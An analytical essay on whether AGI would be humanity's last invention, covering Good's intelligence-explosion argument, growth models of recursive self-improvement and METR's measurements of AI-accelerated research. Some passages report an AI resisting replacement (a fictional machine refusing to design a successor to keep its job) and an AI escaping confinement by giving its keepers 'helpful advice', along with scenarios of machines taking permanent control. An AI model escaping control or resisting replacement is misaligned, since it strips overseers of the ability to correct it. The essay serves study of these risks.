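# Would AGI Be Humanity's Last Invention? Self-Improving AI, Permanent Control and the Great Filter

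## What it means to call AGI the last invention

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. The line between AGI and less capable AI is unclear. In the talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) doubted that AGI is well defined and preferred to think of a continuum.

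The claim that such a machine would be humanity's last invention comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so people could leave the inventing to it. He added the condition, which most people leave out when they quote him, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Other writers have since gone further and described a future in which the machine or its owner rules the world, nobody can remove it, and the rest of history depends on its goals and faults.

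### Good's argument

Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In present terms that is a superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself.
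3. The better machine could do the same, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 2 is reasonable, because if people could design the first machine, a better designer should be able to design one at least as good, and probably better. Step 3 is less well supported. Good's definition compares the machine with people and leaves open how hard each further improvement would be. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, the explosion stops after a few rounds. Stating the exact conditions requires a growth model.

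AGI is also a lower bar than Good's machine, because an AGI only has to match a capable person. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. This was a guess, and he gave no calculation for the doubling. Anyone who calls AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, the last invention is relying on some version of it.

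A machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine does so because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help more, with or without humans in the loop. Associated Press reporters, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), found that some AI companies count any case in which AI feeds back into improving models, while others count only full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." By the broader definition,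 the process started years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. AI agents today run as many copies of the same trained model, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. With no fresh input, the copies converge on the same tasks. This objection applies to real systems but not to Good's machine, which by definition surpasses people at everything and so would notice that it was stuck.

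### The condition that quotations drop

Good's proviso is largely circular, because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it. A machine that gives honest and complete instructions for its own control is already obedient in the way that matters most. A disobedient machine could give bad instructions, and people, who would be far less clever, would have trouble telling the difference.

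Good had stated a more direct condition six years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a good enough machine went to work on designing a better one. Whether this led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing was therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings, though he did not explain how.

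In a 1965 paper, Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine, apparently half in jest. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". He also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. Yet the paper's conclusions repeat the line about the last invention without any proviso, so people who omit the proviso have a precedent in Good's own paper.

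Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that nobody could meet the condition. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good with the proviso intact and complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of keeping it docile:

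- Physical confinement. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers lives through a year in about half a minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.
- Built-in rules. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would favour the dangerous versions.

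The argument about rules is the more worrying of the two because it depends on how people compete and doesn't require any assumption about the machine's goals.

### Three meanings of "last"

The word "need" makes Good's claim fairly modest: people no longer need to invent, because a machine does it better. He had described the same future in earlier papers. In 1959 he expected that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted giant strides in medicine every month, with human scientists perhaps taking "a back seat". In a note printed with that chapter, the editor cautioned that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

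Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, made a fuller case against this meaning in a March 2026 Project Syndicate article, reprinted by Arab News as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* and by the Taipei Times (2026). He had three objections. First, the slowest step in discovery sets the pace. An AGI might transform early medical research, but a drug would still have to get through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulators. Second, an AGI would have to outperform humans using AGI, which is harder than outperforming humans alone. Third, a lot of practical knowledge exists only in people's routines. Delegations from several countries travelled to Ford's factories because they could not learn from blueprints how the work was organised.

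These objections apply more strongly to AGI than to Good's machine. Trials and regulators would slow a superintelligence down, but even if an invention took it ten years, no person would have needed to make it. Frey's point about people working with AI is not decisive either, because Good also expected close human-machine teams to produce the best intellectual work, but only until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Frey's strongest point is an example from the board game go. In 2023, seven years after a program had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. A system can look superior to everybody and still have weaknesses that a modest player can find, so people may announce that a machine meets Good's definition well before it does.

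"Last" can also mean that people no longer get to invent because they are dead or powerless, though invention may continue at a tremendous pace without them. The blogger jefftk (2026) meant this in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, writing that making our last invention "relinquishes our influence over the future". Frey's bottlenecks offer little reassurance here, because people could remain useful to a machine for a long time and still have no say over it.

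Invention might also stop altogether, for machines as well as people. Vinge described such a future, but in a world without an intelligence explosion. If nobody could automate the design of ever more complex hardware, he wrote, performance would level off, and the result would probably look like a golden age and also "an end of progress". He likened this to a forecast by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, and noted that Stent had named superhuman intelligence as something that would overturn the forecast. In Vinge's account, then, intelligent machines would prevent stagnation. The suspicion that they could cause it, by ruling a comfortable world they see no reason to change, needs separate evidence.

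These meanings are easy to confuse. An undated page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes Good as predicting the last invention that mankind "will ever make". Good wrote "need" rather than "will", meaning that people would no longer have to invent things. The page's wording turns this into a forecast that they will stop, for whatever reason.

### The phrase since Good

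The fear of machines being in charge is older than the phrase "last invention". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage "to take control". Good later described how this could happen, but his dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

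The documentary filmmaker James Barrat turned the phrase into a warning with the book *Our Final Invention* (2013). In an excerpt on the website io9, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observed that people who quote Good almost always omit the proviso and the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat read that sentence as Good's Cold War judgement that humanity's problems had outgrown human thinking.

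Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note that he wrote in 1998 for a computing society award, and that Barrat obtained, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. The note is evidence of Good's opinion and adds no new argument, though his reason is close to Vinge's point about competition.

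By 2026 business news was using Good's vocabulary. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the headline "intelligence explosion" on an item in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A month later Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development as it prepared to go public. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote speaker at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul instead defended treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives.

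Writers who quote Good sometimes leave out the proviso. Frey quotes the line about the last invention without it. Salvaggio quotes Good's definition and the passage on the intelligence explosion, but stops just before the sentence that contains both the last invention and the proviso.

### From one invention to a permanent ruler

Good's argument covers machines that improve machines. Getting from there to a fixed future for the whole world takes four steps, and different evidence bears on each.

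1. *AI improves AI, and the gains compound.* Growth models show when compounding would speed up and when it would die away. Measurements inside AI companies show how much faster research goes with AI help.
2. *One system gains control that nobody can check.* The philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the result is a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be a singleton, and so would an AI that ruled alone. No one has ever observed one, so the evidence consists of strategic arguments about leads and rivals and engineering arguments about what a system could seize and hold.
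3. *Nothing outside can remove the controller, so the remaining threats are internal.* This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. The record of states and regimes shows how human rulers have lost power. Engineering bears on whether a machine could avoid faults and gradual changes in its own goals.
4. *The world it rules is destroyed, stagnant or flourishing.* Studies of how AI affects discovery give some early hints about stagnation.

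Astronomers have found no civilisation spreading visibly through space. The great filter is whatever makes it very rare for dead matter to give rise to one. The lack of sightings also bears on the chain, mostly on its later links, because it limits what one can plausibly believe about how often self-improving machines arise elsewhere and what they do next.

Each step in this argument can fail even if others hold. AI could accelerate AI research in several companies and countries at once, with none of them far enough ahead to rule the rest. Control could also come without that acceleration, since a government with only human-level AI might police its population, and eventually its neighbours, far more cheaply than any government can today. A singleton might also form and later lose power.

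In 1962 Good thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government". The scenario is more or less a joke, but it shows that a singleton can emerge without conquest or one side winning a race.

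A chain like this is less likely than any of its parts. If, for illustration, each of the first three links has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 34%. That would be the probability of a permanent AI ruler arising from compounding self-improvement. The probabilities of extinction and stagnation would need separate estimates, because rival machines could kill everyone without any of them ruling first, and Vinge's plateau doesn't require a ruler.

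## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Whether Good's explosion happens depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before, and growth models put that question in terms of a single exponent. Most of them start from this equation, in which A is an AI system's capability, t is time in years, and k and r are constants:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The exponent r controls how strongly that speed depends on the capability already reached. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, and if r is above 1, more than twice as fast.

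Suppose that k is 1 per year and that capability starts at 1:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The system with r = 1.5 follows the formula A = 1/(1 − t/2)², and after two years the bracket is zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, there. Most of the growth comes at the end. A week before that point, capability is about 11,000.

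The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity. Exponential growth describes the early stages of many processes that later level off, and a curve with a singularity could likewise fit a long stretch of AI progress before something stops it. An exponent r above 1 also need not mean a sudden explosion. From the same starting point, the singularity comes after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years if r is 1.1 and a century if r is 1.01.

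### When AI does the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. Such loops are common. For instance, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, but this has not caused explosive growth in the chip industry. The existence of a loop is therefore only weak evidence that an explosion will follow, which also depends on how strong the loop is.

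The usual starting point is a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous growth theory, and its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is the return to research labour. Jones took it to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

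In Jones's model, percentage growth falls as technology advances if the number of researchers is fixed. The economy keeps growing exponentially only because the population also grows exponentially.

AI changes this because people can copy software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply Jones's theory to AI research, and Ord gives a simple version of the derivation. Let A be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. Then:

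1. The research workforce is L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power. AI that is twice as efficient gives twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. With C fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore explodes only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research labour outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.9 instead, every doubling lowers it by about 13%, even though AI is doing all the work.

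The same formula gives a rough date for the singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work as an illustration. (A λ above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which Jones ruled out.) If capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after about 17 months. When they let improvements arrive at random times, the threshold stays the same, but the model gives a distribution of possible dates. As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about its date does not shrink relative to the time remaining.

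Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the size of the workforce explodes in the derivation. He regards it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

Davidson and colleagues also include loops outside software. Progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Researchers at the organisation Forethought put the odds that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These odds are judgements, supported by qualitative explanations. A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek gives the ordering some support.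 They find that machines able to build more machines would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research "may not produce it in isolation". On these estimates, the software loop is the least likely to sustain accelerating progress, but it is the quickest because it doesn't require building factories.

### How long each round takes

In the basic equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity. Ord's paper, from August 2026, shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Consider

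dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate keeps rising with the logarithm, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three.

In general, if capability A rises at speed f(A), each small step takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), and there is a singularity if the times for all the steps, however high, add up to a finite total. The total is finite when f(A) is A^1.001 but infinite when it is A log A. Ord thinks the logarithm could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form, since he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

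This result matters little on its own, because it holds only if the equation is almost exactly right. Ord's more important result concerns generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build. The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, but in practice people or AI systems have to design, train and test the successor before it can do any research.

Suppose that each round of self-improvement doubles capability, and that the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4 of a year and so on. The first three finish after 1.75 years, and the total never passes two years, however many rounds are added. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into two years, and capability goes to infinity at the end of that time. If every round takes a year instead, capability rises 1,024-fold in ten years but is still finite at any date. This would be true even if each improvement were astronomically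 larger than the one before, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit. The first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. Ord proves that a singularity needs the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. The condition on the gains is easy to meet, because if infinitely many rounds fit into two years, adding one point of capability per round makes the total gain infinite.

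Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had described a case like this in 1985. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI took over the research behind these doublings, each one would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next, so the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, reaching a singularity after four years. Real chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital, and a new kind of chip takes time to manufacture however fast its designers think.

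Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so the gains soon run out. Li and colleagues, using different mathematics, also found that any fixed delay rules out a singularity in their delayed-feedback models.

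Growth can still be very fast when rounds have a minimum length. If the rounds in the halving example can't get shorter than one week, capability starts doubling every week after six rounds, just under two years in. If nothing else got in the way, it would rise by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in the following year, although this is technically ordinary exponential growth. Ord expects a softer version of this path, with exponential growth at human speed, then an acceleration as AI shortens the rounds, then faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

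### The elasticity condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, work with elasticities instead of fixed exponents. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They ask what happens to the speed of algorithmic progress when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with human labour and computing power held constant. The effect runs along two paths:

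- Self-feedback. Existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, whoever is looking for it.
- The core loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities at its two stages.

Adding the paths gives the total elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if the total is above one. Suppose that self-feedback is 0.4, that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 1%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The percentage growth rate falls by about 7% with every doubling of efficiency, gradually approaching zero. If more capable AI became more useful to researchers, so that a 1% gain in capability sped up algorithmic progress by 1.4%, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and each doubling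 would raise the growth rate by about 7%.

If the elasticities are constant and AI supplies all the labour, this is Jones's condition again, with self-feedback equal to 1 − β and the core loop equal to λ. The newer version has two advantages: the elasticities can change as AI improves, and companies could in principle measure them. The paper's rough calibration puts the total below one at present. AI could take over all AI research without setting off Good's explosion, because the total can still be below one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker outcome, in which the growth rate keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs.

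Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold from the theory of systems with delayed feedback. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. With a gain of 6, half of it surviving and a hardening rate of 2, R is 1.5, and a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. With a gain of 3 and the other values unchanged, R is 0.75 and the effect fades.

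The idea of self-improving machines is older than AI research. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces it to John von Neumann, who began thinking about machines that build machines in the late 1940s. He argued that machines below a "critical size" of complexity would each make a simpler one, while above that size the process could become "explosive".

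Burtsev's main point is that fast progress need not be self-amplifying. Spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up everything, including the exhaustion of easy ideas, and in his basic model it leaves R unchanged. AI capability could therefore rise quickly while R is below one. R could also pass one without anybody noticing, because the amplification starts slowly. In one of his scenarios, R never reaches one, yet AI assistance still brings AGI forward from 24 years away to about 21, and superintelligence from 96 years away to about 74. With a much stronger gain, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence after 4.95. Burtsev chose these settings to show how the model behaves, not to make forecasts.

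The feedback loop can also span more than one company. For example, if two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, neither amplifies its own progress, but if they pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.5, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.2.

### Bottlenecks

An elasticity above one today could later fall below one, because research needs several inputs and AI may multiply only some of them. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

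Human labour is the most obvious shortage. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that Jones-type models treat quantity as a substitute for quality, implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli splits research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and separates the share of tasks AI can perform from how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

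If AI gets more efficient without taking on new tasks, the tasks left to people become the limit on research. Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks and is infinitely good at them. If extra work on one task cannot make up for any missing work on another, Tadepalli's formula caps total research at 10 times what the people could do alone. With his baseline degree of substitution between tasks, the cap is about 370 times. The cap therefore depends heavily on the degree of substitution, which economists know only roughly.

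If AI takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work, and the AI workforce never grows. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to take on new tasks and to become more efficient. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that has to exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking on new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both requirements hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence. Other published estimates of the return to software research have central values from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models, so they fall on both sides of the threshold.

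Experiments need computing power as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. If ideas have to be tested at scale to be useful, a shortage of chips would hold up a million AI researchers. But they might also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive, and Tadepalli's model omits experimental computing. His 49% therefore does not account for the possibility that a shortage of experiments would stop the process.

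Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would limit AI progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering of text and better material for later training. If so, better algorithms alone will achieve little. Another group of researchers concluded that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage matter less. AI can also help make data, for example by building environments in which a model learns by trial and error. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer.

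The last shortage is of computing power for training. Models usually assume that capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computing. Evidence from Hans Gundlach and co-authors suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula min(A, T) × T, which multiplies T by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the usual formula, but under this one it stays at 100 until somebody builds more data centres. The real limit may be milder, since researchers with growing budgets had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a small one.

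Uneven progress can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. While the improvement lasted, it could look like the start of an explosion. AI might also get rapidly better at optimising code, where success is easy to check, and hardly better at work that needs judgement. Algorithms would then improve faster while most of the economy changed little.

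Each of these shortages could slow a software explosion, and it would be surprising if none did. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but the equations alone don't show whether it would.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers argued about this question before economists modeled it mathematically. David Chalmers (2010) defended Good's claim that each machine could design one more intelligent than itself.

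The weak point of Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is that the improvements must stay large. Suppose that the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third 5% more intelligent than the second, the fourth 2.5% more intelligent than the third, and so on for ever. Every machine is better than its designer, as the argument requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

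He defended this by observing that small differences in people's ability can lead to huge differences in what they produce. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, but his ideas helped produce the computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". An online *Summary* of the article gives two of his objections. The first is that the Turing example covers only one point on the scale of intelligence, while Chalmers needs a claim about the whole scale, including parts far above any human. The second is that large increases in inputs may produce only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but computers did not become 33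 million times more intelligent.

The objection about Turing is correct, and Ord's mathematics supports it. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every level of capability, so no observation at one level can establish it. For the same reason, diminishing returns over the observed range cannot rule out stronger returns at higher levels, and Thorstad's complaint about thin evidence also applies to anyone confident that the process will fizzle. Newer evidence has widened the observed range a little. Li and colleagues point to the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all by an internal model, but add that such results do not establish that AI research has become self-amplifying.

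The hardware objection is weaker than it looks. "33 million times more intelligent" has no meaning without a unit of intelligence. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where the same progress appears as a roughly linear rise in ratings and an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If intelligence is something like the logarithm of computing power, it rises slowly while computing power grows exponentially, but it still reaches infinity if computing power does. The past fifty years also provide little evidence about feedback, because for nearly all of that time chips could not do AI research.

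Only Thorstad's point about the burden of proof remains, and it seems fair. Chalmers's argument gives a reason to expect machines that improve on their designers, but much less reason to expect a superintelligence, which would require the improvements to continue far past human level before they shrank.

### Why the models cannot settle it

These models show which conditions produce which kinds of growth, but not whether those conditions hold, and that will be hard to measure near the threshold. In the first equation, with k = 1 and a starting capability of 1, a system with r = 0.9 reaches 2.6 after one year and a system with r = 1.1 reaches 2.9. An ordinary benchmark error could hide that difference, yet the first system's percentage growth rate keeps falling, while the second system's capability becomes infinite in the tenth year. Even a perfect measurement of r would apply only to the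 range measured.

Growth rates can keep rising without leading to a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, since these limit how explosive the process can get.

The choice of measure can mislead in another way. Suppose capability means the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That number goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task, even though the system may still be worse than a person at learning something new. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, and that only the latter feeds the self-improvement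 loop.

The models also don't predict how high the plateau is. In Burtsev's main scenarios, he sets the ceiling at the start, and a scientific breakthrough would move it. Ord lists several places where progress might stop, including the best possible use of silicon chips, the best possible neural network, the limits of the available training data, and flaws in the AI that started the process. Some of these could lie far below the limits of intelligence, so two explosions that started from different systems might look the same at first but end at quite different levels.

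The danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

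## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Whether self-improvement compounds depends on how strongly each gain in AI capability speeds up the research that leads to the next. During 2026, outside evaluators and the AI companies themselves began to publish rough measurements. People often use them to support three different claims:

- Speed-up. Researchers get more done with AI than they would without it.
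- Full automation. AI does all the research, including the choice of what to work on.
- Self-sustaining acceleration. Progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs.

A company can have a large speed-up while people still run everything, and even full automation need not make the acceleration self-sustaining.

The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is an experiment in which people do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. METR began a follow-up with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work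 without AI, so the study probably missed some of the people who gained most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once. Later evidence mostly compares one period with another, which makes it hard to separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment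 but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these results for growth in the score since October 2025, compared with the rate before:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
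| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis, so the wider range is a better guide to how uncertain the figure is. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

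METR also guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be unsure.

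### Other explanations for the doubling

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic was catching up with an older advance. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, and the two changes look alike.

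The timing favours this explanation, at least for how the acceleration began. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI can help with work it doesn't lead, but it is hard to see how it could have caused most of an acceleration that started the previous autumn. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but claims that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. For that to be true, the other factors must have faded as AI replaced them, with little visible change in the trend. OpenAI's faster growth had lasted without any such replacement. METR may have good evidence that the cause changed, but it has not made that evidence public.

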